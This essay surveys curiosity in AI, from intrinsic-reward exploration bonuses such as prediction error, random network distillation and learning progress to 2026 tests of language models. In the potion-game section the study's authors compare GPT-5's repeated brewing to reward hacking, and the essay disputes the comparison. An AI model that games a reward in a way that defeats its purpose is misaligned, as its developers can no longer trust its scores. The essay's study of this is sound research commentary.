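It is often hard to say where a language model's goals came from, if it has any. It is easier with some other agents, because engineers programmed in a reward for finding things out. Most of these agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number, called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward in the long run.

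Trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. If the first points in a game come after hundreds of correct moves, an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random may never score, and then it has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add a bonus for exploring. At each step *t*, the agent receives

*r*ₜ = *e*ₜ + *i*ₜ,

where *e*ₜ is the reward from the task and *i*ₜ is an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own software computes. What the agent learns to look for depends on how its designers define *i*ₜ.

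### Surprise, novelty and progress

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for being surprised. The agent has a network that predicts its next observation, and the bonus is the size of the error:

*i*ₜ = ‖*x̂*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ₊₁‖²,

where *x̂* is the prediction and *x* is what the agent observes. The network keeps learning, so situations that the agent often visits become predictable and stop earning a bonus. As Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, put it, the agent gets "bored" and turns to parts of its environment that it can't yet predict.

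With camera images, much of the error comes from things that don't matter. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in a breeze, but an agent looking for the way out of a garden has no use for the answer. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had a network look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. To do this, the network needs only those features of an image, φ(*x*), that are relevant to the agent's actions. The bonus is the error in predicting these features:

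*i*ₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(*x*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²,

where η sets the size of the bonus.

Random network distillation rewards novelty without predicting the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave a network *f* random weights and never changed them. Another network, *f̂*, learned to copy its output for the images the agent saw. The bonus is the copying error:

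*i*ₜ = ‖*f̂*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖².

The output of *f* has no meaning, but *f̂* copies it best for images like those it was trained on. A large error on an image therefore indicates that the agent has rarely seen similar ones.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes what the agent thinks. If the agent gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *P*(*h*), and observing *x* changes this to *P*(*h* | *x*), the bonus is

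*i* = Σₕ *P*(*h* | *x*) log₂ [*P*(*h* | *x*) / *P*(*h*)].

Suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to a key opening the red door and 50% to it opening the blue one. Trying the key shows which door it opens and earns the agent a reward of one bit. Tossing a coin that the agent already models as fair earns no reward, even though the agent can't predict how the coin will land.

Learning progress is the fall in prediction error. In his 1991 paper, Schmidhuber had one network estimate how unreliable another network's predictions were, and rewarded the agent when the estimate fell. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later used a version for robots that compares recent errors with earlier ones in similar situations:

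*i*ₜ = (average earlier error) − (average recent error).

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) generalised the idea from prediction to data compression. On this account, an observation is interesting while the agent is still finding shorter ways to describe it. A dark room and a screen full of white noise are both boring, because the agent has nothing left to learn about the room and can never learn to compress the noise.

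### The noisy television

A hypothetical agent is in a room with a puzzle it can learn to solve and a television that shows random images. Its prediction error for the television stays at 0.9 forever, while its error for the puzzle falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

| Look | Television: error | Puzzle: error | Television: progress | Puzzle: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
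| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 and later | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is prediction error, the agent earns more from the television than from the puzzle from the start. Over a hundred looks, it earns 90 from the television and 11.4 from the puzzle, so it learns to watch television. If the reward is learning progress, the agent earns nothing from the television and a total of 0.7 from the puzzle. The puzzle gives no more reward after the fifth look, so the agent does better by finding a new one.

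An agent rewarded for information gain also avoids the trap once it has worked out that the images are random. With random network distillation, the agent avoids it if the television has a limited number of images, because each becomes familiar. If the images never repeat, the outcome depends on how well the copying network generalises to new ones.

The features that Pathak and colleagues used solve only part of the problem. When they filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the agent still learned to reach its goal every time, because its actions had no effect on the noise. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that the method fails if the agent has a remote control, because changing the channel is an action, so the features have to include what is on the screen.

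Rewarding learning progress has its own difficulties. Errors fluctuate, so a drop from 0.92 to 0.88 on the television can look like progress, and the agent needs many observations to tell the difference. A hard problem can also look as unlearnable as the television. If the error would stay at 0.8 for a thousand attempts before falling, an agent that follows recent progress will probably give up too early. Measuring progress also takes a lot of computation, which is one reason many later experiments used prediction error or novelty instead.

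In Schmidhuber's small early test, the agent moved around a world with 100 states, some of which responded at random. Its predictions of the non-random responses improved up to ten times faster than those of an agent that explored at random, because it stopped visiting places where it had nothing to learn.

### Playing games without keeping score

Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity bonus in a maze from the game *Doom*, where the game's only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, it always learned to find the vest with the bonus and never did without it. They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got more than 30% of the way through the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to places it could already predict. It couldn't get past a pit that required 15 to 20 key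 presses in a specific order.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the signal that a life had ended, since an agent can learn a lot about a game from trying to stay alive. With features like Pathak's, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing restores the familiar wall, which earns the agent less reward. When two such agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

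These scores depend partly on how the games are designed. Designers put points where they want players to go and keep players interested by showing them new things. An agent that looks for new things will therefore collect points without being rewarded for them. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, novelty is less closely correlated with points, and the agents did worse than random play.

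The same study tested the effect of a noisy television by putting a screen in a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned to reach the goal drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached it consistently.

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The first level has 24 rooms, and a player has to avoid skulls, find keys and get into a room behind two locked doors to finish it. The random network distillation agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human player. A similar agent with no bonus averaged 2,497, and one with a prediction-error bonus averaged 400.

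To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, the experimenters had the game sometimes repeat the last button press at random. This unintentionally created the equivalent of a noisy television. An agent at the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict which room it would be in next, so the agent with the prediction-error bonus spent its time going back and forth between them.

The winning agent also had weaknesses. To finish the first level, it had to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors that gave points immediately. It rarely did this, because its bonus rewarded nearby novelty more than following a long plan. Once it had collected the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous positions remained rare in its experience.

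Random network distillation's score also depended on more than its bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses in the same agent and found that an older one, based on estimates of how often the agent had seen similar images, did as well as the newer ones, scoring about 5,000 points. Although the comparison left out other techniques that had helped random network distillation, it suggests that the definition of novelty mattered less than the headline scores implied.

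### Do people follow learning progress?

In 2008 Schmidhuber suggested testing whether people find an activity most rewarding when their predictions are improving fastest. Ten and colleagues (2021) ran a related experiment in which people moved freely between four learning games, one of which couldn't be learned because its answers were random. People's performance helped explain why they avoided the easy games, but the models that best predicted their choices also included learning progress.

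This makes it more plausible that the engineers' formula captures something about human curiosity. The formula explains how people choose between activities better than it explains why they want the answer to a particular question, since someone who pays to learn trivia isn't following a trend in their errors. Information gain doesn't fit this case perfectly either. In its simplest form, it predicts that people who have no idea of the answer will be the most curious, because they would learn the most, but in Kang's trivia experiment they were among the least curious.

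### Can curiosity arise without a designer?

Schmidhuber thought designers should build curiosity into agents. A sufficiently general learner could discover for itself that exploring brings more reward, but he argued that this might take an enormous amount of computation, especially where rewards are rare. Yann LeCun has also proposed hard-wiring basic drives into AI systems. Drives can also arise without a designer, as they did in evolution, and researchers have imitated this process in simple cases.

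Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) separated an agent's reward from its fitness, which was how much food it ate in its lifetime. They searched for the reward function *r*\* that would make an agent fittest if it learned from that reward:

*r*\* = arg maxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the life of an agent that learns from *r*, and *F*(*h*) is its fitness. The food was in boxes, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward functions paid the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating, so it already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Opening boxes was useful for getting food, but the agent learned to do it for its own sake.

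Alet and colleagues (2020) used a computer search to find curiosity algorithms. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method of this kind, in which an outer search tries small programs that compute a bonus and an inner process trains an ordinary agent with each one. Some of the programs that Alet and colleagues found in a simple grid world also worked in quite different tasks, such as controlling simulated robots. No person wrote these programs, but the researchers supplied the parts the search combined and decided that each program should compute a bonus.

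More recently, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether an agent needs a bonus to explore at all. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* compares such an agent to a child playing hide-and-seek, who checks unfamiliar places because what she learns will help her win later rounds. They trained a language model to choose between three slot machines with unknown payouts and rewarded it only for winning. The payouts stayed the same for an average of 30 rounds and then changed. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by someone who knows the payouts, the model scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method designed to balance exploring against winning, scored 0.61.

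The agent stopped exploring when exploration had no use. The score fell to 0.04 when the payouts changed after every round on average, and to −0.05 when the agent's memory was very short. The results were similar in a grid world where the agent had to find a goal without falling into holes. This is good evidence of instrumental exploration, which differs from intrinsic curiosity because an intrinsically curious agent would have a reason to keep trying the machines even if it could never use what it learned.

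The researchers also gave the agent more help than the paper's title suggests. They supplied varied experience by training the model on data from agents that acted at random, and they filled its memory with random play before each test. In the slot-machine task, the agent still explored when training rewarded it only for the current round. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its payout estimates varied much as random guesses would, which led it to try different machines. If so, some of its exploration was not a means to later reward.

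*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem that can stop agents from learning to explore from task rewards alone. An agent can't tell that a piece of information is valuable until it knows how to use it, and it can't learn how to use it until it has found it. Training exploration separately, with a reward for finding information relevant to the task, gave better results in complex tasks.

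Designers can also encourage exploration through the way they score an agent. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) scores an agent on the best result from several tries. Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and another pays either 1 or 0, with equal probability. With one try, the safe option is better because the other pays 0.5 on average. If the agent can try both and keep the better result, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the uncertain option is worth trying. In a large open-ended game, this scoring method did about as well as a standard method with a carefully tuned bonus for varied behaviour.

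These experiments suggest that designers don't have to write a curiosity bonus to get an agent that seeks information, as long as something else makes information useful to the agent or to the process that shapes it. For agents that seek information even when they can't use it, the clearest successes still come from building in a bonus or searching for one.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

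A language model that earns rewards for correct answers may settle too early on one way of solving problems. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with a bonus for answers that the model itself found surprising:

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log π(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the problem, *o*₁ to *o*_T are the tokens of the answer, and π is the probability that the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the bonus is about 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. Dai and colleagues limited the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward, because otherwise the model might learn to write strange answers instead of correct ones.

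The bonus raised a small model's average score on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%, but only when Dai and colleagues phased it out during training. When they kept it at full strength throughout, the average stayed at 48.2%. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared during ordinary training. This could matter for curiosity, because a system that is equally confident about everything has no way to detect gaps in its knowledge.

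Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object that a bonus like this rewards the model for producing unusual text, whereas curiosity should be about how the world responds. They argue more generally that current language-model agents explore by varying what they sample, not by trying to improve their predictions.

The paper's own definition draws on the research tradition that Schmidhuber, a co-author, helped to found. It requires a curious agent to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it learns after the original observations have left its context. A further requirement, choosing what to investigate, applies only to open-ended curiosity. An agent testing a new material could qualify if it compares rival hypotheses and runs the experiment most likely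 to decide between them, but not if it runs varied experiments in an arbitrary order.

The criticism of surprise at one's own words is convincing, but it applies less clearly to another bonus that Dai and colleagues tried. They trained several estimators to predict the reward that an unfinished answer would earn, and gave the model an extra reward when the estimators disagreed. The predicted reward depends on whether a checking program accepts the answer, so the estimators are predicting something outside the model's own text. This bonus also raised the average modestly, from 46.5% to as much as 48.6%.

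The requirement that learning last seems too strict for curiosity. A person with severe amnesia can want to know who is at the door, even if they will forget the answer within minutes. Amayuelas and colleagues' requirement that the agent act in order to learn is easier to defend. They propose offering the agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and checking whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when researchers remove the reward for learning.

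Some recent systems come closer to their definition. In AutoDiscovery, a language model rates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment on real data. The system favours lines of inquiry that change these ratings a lot, which is a form of information gain. In WorldLLM, a model revises written hypotheses about its environment while an agent looks for observations that those hypotheses predict badly. People still supply the datasets for AutoDiscovery and the range of possible hypotheses for WorldLLM.

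Curiosity can come from an instruction instead of a reward. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, found that a small language-model agent explored its files only when its prompt encouraged it to, and then often reread the same ones.

### Is maximising a curiosity reward wanting to know?

An agent that learns from one of these bonuses seeks information or novelty without needing any further benefit, so it can meet the thin notion of intrinsic curiosity. Those who think it also wants to know things can argue that the bonus has the same function as human curiosity, because it draws a learner towards what it hasn't yet learned and shrinks as it learns. Human curiosity presumably also depends on reward signals in the brain, and we don't say that people want only those signals.

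Reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent, and the agent needn't represent that number as a goal. So the objection that the agent wants reward, and seeks information only to get it, doesn't necessarily hold. When Pathak and colleagues ran their Mario agent on new levels without further training, reward no longer affected it, but on one of these levels it still got much further than an agent trained there from scratch.

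A better objection is that the agent has no question in mind. Someone who wants to know where a door leads has some idea of what would count as an answer and can tell when they have found it. Random network distillation gives the agent a single number for how unfamiliar a whole image is, which doesn't identify what the agent has yet to learn about it. The agent that kept jumping over the skull wasn't trying to learn anything about skulls. A system that keeps track of competing hypotheses and looks for evidence to decide between them has something much more like a question, whether or not it cares about the answer.

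One could test for this in the way psychologists test whether a rat presses a lever out of habit. The experimenter would show the agent what is behind a door before it gets there, then see whether it still goes to look. An agent that wanted to know where the door led should lose interest in that door but not in others. The agent that did well at *Montezuma's Revenge* would probably fail this test. Seeing pictures of the next room would reduce its bonus for entering, but it would learn about the reduction only by going in.

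## Tests of curiosity in language models

The agent that did well at *Montezuma's Revenge* explored because its programmers rewarded it for finding unfamiliar images. Developers usually train language models without such a reward. If these models look for information, the tendency must come from the human text they learned to predict, or from later training that rewarded something else, such as finishing a task.

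Tests of curiosity in language models have produced results that seem to conflict. In April 2026, researchers reported that agents often ignored a file containing the complete answer to their task. In September, another model learned to play unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people typically need. The two studies used different models and gave them different reasons to explore.

### Games without instructions

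The coloured-grid puzzles on which o3 scored 87.5% came with worked examples. In March 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs those tests, released a series of games without worked examples. In *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it described the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that players couldn't rely on cultural knowledge. In one game, a player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner.

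The prompt gives models one hint, that they are playing a game and their goal is to win. They have to work out what winning involves, but the goal gives them a reason to explore. The games therefore test instrumental exploration, and a model could do well without any interest in how the games work.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and a model takes *a*, the model scores

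(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels, which combine rules from earlier ones, count for more. ARC Prize says that humans score 100%, but this means only that people can finish every game. Ten people tried each one, and the designers kept the games that at least two of them had finished.

Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better that spring. Difficulty with visual perception wasn't the main problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game, but 97.1% when it used a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. The harness didn't help it on another game.

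ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, along with the reasoning the two models wrote as they played. The models tried things out and often noticed what each key did, but they usually failed to combine these observations into a theory of the game. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. But it never worked out that it should use the two together to copy the pattern.

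The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training text, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Finishing a level could also reinforce a false belief. Opus finished the first level of one game believing wrongly that a click teleported its character, and then got stuck on the second level, where the mistake mattered.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 kept considering new theories without committing to any. On Loewenstein's account, Opus faced the more serious obstacle to curiosity, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer doesn't notice a gap in their knowledge.

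GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Another run with its reasoning preserved scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many per level on average.

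The model kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand that it made up as it went. When ARC Prize also let it write code, it wrote a program for one maze game that checked its predictions against what it observed. This comes close to what Amayuelas and colleagues require of a curious agent.

Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. When its reasoning was preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning-effort setting, but when it had only notes, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Some of its success is therefore due to the whole agent, including the software that stores the model's reasoning.

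If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, the skill may also be narrower than it looks. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it. The designers of the new series made the private games unlike the public ones so that such training would be less useful.

ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, so each has fixed rules to discover and a definite point at which the player wins. Curious people often investigate questions that may have no answer, and nobody tells them when they have found one.

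### An answer the agents ignored

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use helpful information that they come across without looking for it. They planted a complete solution to each task in three standard tests. In Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage emails, notes and calendars through simulated apps, the list of available commands included one that, according to its description, "returns the complete solution to this task".

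The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning.

| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of runs and used it in 0.5%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. They also say that even well-configured agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. This second claim is too strong for Terminal-Bench, where GLM-4.7 saw the file in 78.6% of runs and opened or used it in 49.9%, which is about 63% of the runs in which the model saw the file.

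More reasoning led to more use of the planted solution on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs on its lowest reasoning setting and 37% on its highest. On AppWorld it hardly ever used the solution on any setting. Adding "Be curious" and a warning against assuming that the given approach was best raised use only from 29% to 30%, but an instruction to investigate every file before going on raised it to 37%. With this instruction, the agent also solved more of the ordinary tasks, which had no planted solution, than with any other prompt.

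Extra tools made agents less likely to use what they found. gpt-oss-120b solved more SWE-Bench tasks when it had a tool for editing files, but its use of the planted solution fell from 17% to 11% in one harness and from 16% to 8% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the tool triggers a learned routine of editing without looking around first.

Narrow training had a similar effect. The researchers trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved 44% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 35% for the broadly trained copy, but it used the planted solution less often. When each copy had ten attempts at a task, the broadly trained one solved slightly more. Narrow training seems to have strengthened one way of doing the tasks at the expense of others. It doesn't always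 make agents less observant, though. In SWE-Bench, a copy trained on software repairs used planted solutions in 21% of runs, compared with 15% for the broadly trained copy.

Engländer and colleagues tested whether the agents had noticed the solution but refused to use it, perhaps because they thought that would be cheating. They had GLM-4.7 read what two of the models, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself, wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use, and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. In more than 96% of these cases on SWE-Bench, the agents' reasoning didn't mention the solution at all.

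The categories did not include refusing to use the file because it seemed like cheating, although such a refusal would probably have counted as a preference for the agent's own approach. An agent might also have a reason that it never writes down. But naming the file README.md, a name that agents routinely open, made no difference. When the researchers interrupted the agent as it found the file and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. The question did not explicitly permit using the file, so any scruples must have been weak enough for a hint to overcome. Failure to see that the file mattered better explains most of the results.

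That failure is closer to inattention than to a lack of desire to know. Curiosity doesn't determine whether someone uses a ready-made answer, since a person who loves puzzles may refuse to look at it and a person with no interest in the task may be glad of the shortcut. The study also counts a model as using an unexpected file whether it opens the file to see what it contains, which could be a sign of curiosity, or runs it to finish the job, which needn't be. The models tested were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may behave differently.

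### Choosing what to learn

The agents in these tests had a task to complete. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (March 2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let models choose what to learn.

The task is a game about brewing six potions, each of which requires two or four ingredients in the right order. On every turn, the player picks a potion, chooses the ingredients and sees whether the flask fills. After a short practice, the player has 144 free turns, followed by a surprise test on all six recipes. The 175 people in the study got no extra payment or course credit for learning the recipes.

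Five models played the same game as text, 50 times each. One of them, Centaur, had learned from the results of psychology experiments in order to imitate people. To measure how widely players spread their choices, Molinaro and colleagues used entropy,

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of free turns spent on potion *i*. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one who picks all six equally often.

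| Player | Success on free turns | Success on the test | Chose the same potion as last time | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept brewing it. Knowing one recipe out of six should give a test score of about 17%, and GPT-5 did little better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list, usually without finding its recipe, while Centaur switched often and learned little. People tried all the potions, gradually learned most of the recipes and then tended to rehearse them in cycles.

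Step-by-step reasoning didn't make GPT-5 explore more. It succeeded on 99% of its free turns and repeated its last choice 98% of the time. The text format doesn't explain the narrow choices either. When GPT-5.4 played on a web page like the one people had used, it still repeated its previous potion on 84% of turns, often without having found the recipe.

Molinaro and colleagues compare this behaviour to reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The comparison seems unfair, because GPT-5's instructions explained how to make potions and then asked which one it would like to create. Making the same potion successfully more than a hundred times was a reasonable way to play. People may also have explored because repeating one potion 144 times is boring, or because students in a psychology experiment may expect a test, rather than because they wanted to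 know the recipes. However, telling models to act as such students made little difference overall, so the models' behaviour wasn't simply due to missing that information about the setting.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an important exception. It learned nearly all the recipes without being told to, and often went back over them in cycles, as people did. It may have inferred that learning every recipe was the point of the game, but its behavior still shows that a language model can explore widely without being instructed to.

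A single model's results can also depend on the story around the task. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on free turns rose from 7% to 45%. The model still repeated the same choice almost every time, so the new story improved its search for a solution much more than it widened its range of interests.

### Curiosity by questionnaire

Psychologists often measure curiosity by asking people about it. In *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (October 2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues gave nine models a standard questionnaire with 24 statements about different kinds of curiosity. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated how well each statement described them on a scale from 1 to 7. On enjoyment of exploration, GPT-4o averaged 6.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 7, compared with 5.0 for people. Every model scored below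 people on tolerance of the stress that new situations can bring.

If the answers reflect a stable trait, those about the same kind of curiosity should be consistent with each other. On a measure of this consistency from 0 to 1, people scored above 0.8 for every kind of curiosity, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61. DeepSeek scored 1 for enjoyment of exploration, but it gave every statement the highest rating, so this score is weak evidence of a trait.

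Because of such problems, Wang and colleagues also ran three behavioural checks. In the first, models tried to complete words with missing letters and could then give up part of a reward to see the answer. They did so 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 38% for people. In the second, the researchers asked models to imagine being in a submarine and choose between a window that might show any of three kinds of fish and a more uncertain one with six possible kinds. All the models chose the more uncertain window less often than people did. In the third, models chatted with a stranger played by GPT-4o, and the researchers counted how many questions each model asked. GPT and Gemini models asked more than people, while DeepSeek and Llama asked slightly fewer.

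These tests are weak evidence that models want to know things. Losing part of an imaginary reward matters to a model only if it cares about the reward. Developers also train chatbots to be good company, and sometimes to seem curious, so the questions they ask a stranger may be trained politeness. A single underlying trait also would not easily explain why models were so eager in the test with missing words and so cautious in the one with fish.

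Wang and colleagues first concluded that language models have the potential for humanlike curiosity. Their evidence better supports the conclusion in the published version, *Why Did Apple Fall* (2026), that the models' humanlike patterns don't reflect an intrinsic trait of curiosity.

They did find that asking questions can help a model think, whether or not the questions come from curiosity. Qwen2.5-7B solved 54.6% of a set of mathematics problems after training on plain solutions, and 64.8% after training on solutions with added questions such as "What if?" and "Why?". But GPT-4o had rewritten the solutions to add these questions, and it may have improved them in other ways too.

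### Choosing an experiment

In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and human experts choose the most informative experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so the comparison tested how well they designed experiments and drew conclusions.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as these experts in its experiments. The efficiency of models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

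This is strong evidence that a current model can seek out useful information when it has a problem to solve and can learn from each result. The evidence is weaker when models have to supply more of the question themselves. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six frontier models to read seven recent papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. Three models acting as auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But the six models didn't reliably pick out their best ideas, since their top-ranked proposals weren't clearly better than the ones they had written down first.

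*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by language-model agents with the work that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The agents fell well short of people's research taste, and collecting up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. Agreement with human researchers is a debatable standard, since they follow fashions and an unusual question may be a good one. However, the comparison gives no evidence that the agents chose well by some other standard.

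### Being able to explore and being inclined to

Most of these results fit together if we separate the ability to explore when it helps reach a goal from the inclination to explore without being asked. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a goal, and finding things out was the way to reach it. GPT-5 had no stated reason to learn a second recipe, and mostly didn't learn one. The planted solutions fall in between because they would have helped, but only if an agent took an interest in something outside its plan.

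Training is a plausible explanation. If developers reward finished tasks, they favour models that look for what a task requires and ignore the rest. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the examples agents learn from make this worse, because the results of each action nearly always fit the expert's plan, so agents get little practice at responding to surprises. The researchers tried three ways to provide this practice, including removing files during a task and restoring them later. None made agents more likely to use the planted solutions.

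One difficulty with this account is that the newest models were tested for ability, while older ones were tested for inclination. GPT-5.4 was tested for both and did badly, scoring 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and making a very narrow choice of potions. It may have stuck to one potion partly because it was bad at finding recipes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro explored the potions thoroughly, although a later model in the same family scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so inclination doesn't simply follow from ability. A proper comparison would require giving the same model both kinds of test. Researchers could have Astra play the potion game, or let it keep playing an ARC-AGI-3 game after it had won.

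### The motive that Brainard thinks is missing

Brainard's argument against curious AI is about motivation, so it doesn't depend on how well a model can explore. Brainard imagines two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book to fulfil a commission. The other starts with a vague idea and wants to see what she can make. Only the second is motivated by curiosity.

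Brainard thinks language models lack this motive because they pursue nothing unless told to. They take on preferences from their makers, their users and the people who wrote their training text, and these shape what they do. But Brainard argues that the preferences don't matter to the models themselves.

Brainard adds that many animals are curious without being especially intelligent, so we shouldn't expect curiosity to appear just because models become more intelligent. The argument concerns the models available in the summer of 2023, and Brainard doesn't rule out curiosity in future systems.

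Astra's scores and the TasteVal results don't count against this argument. A private detective can be very good at finding things out without caring about the answers, and both models were working on problems that other people had set.

Brainard also uses a principle from the philosopher Lani Watson, who holds that it is generally a mistake to call someone curious about a subject if they turn down easily available information about it. Watson's example is a student who claims to be curious about a point in a lecture but won't stay for a few minutes to hear more, even though he has nothing else to do. The agents that ignored planted solutions resemble this student somewhat, but most of them never mentioned the solution and may not have noticed it, in which case they didn't turn it down. The comparison fits better for the runs in which gpt-oss-120b mentioned the file and then carried on without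 opening it.

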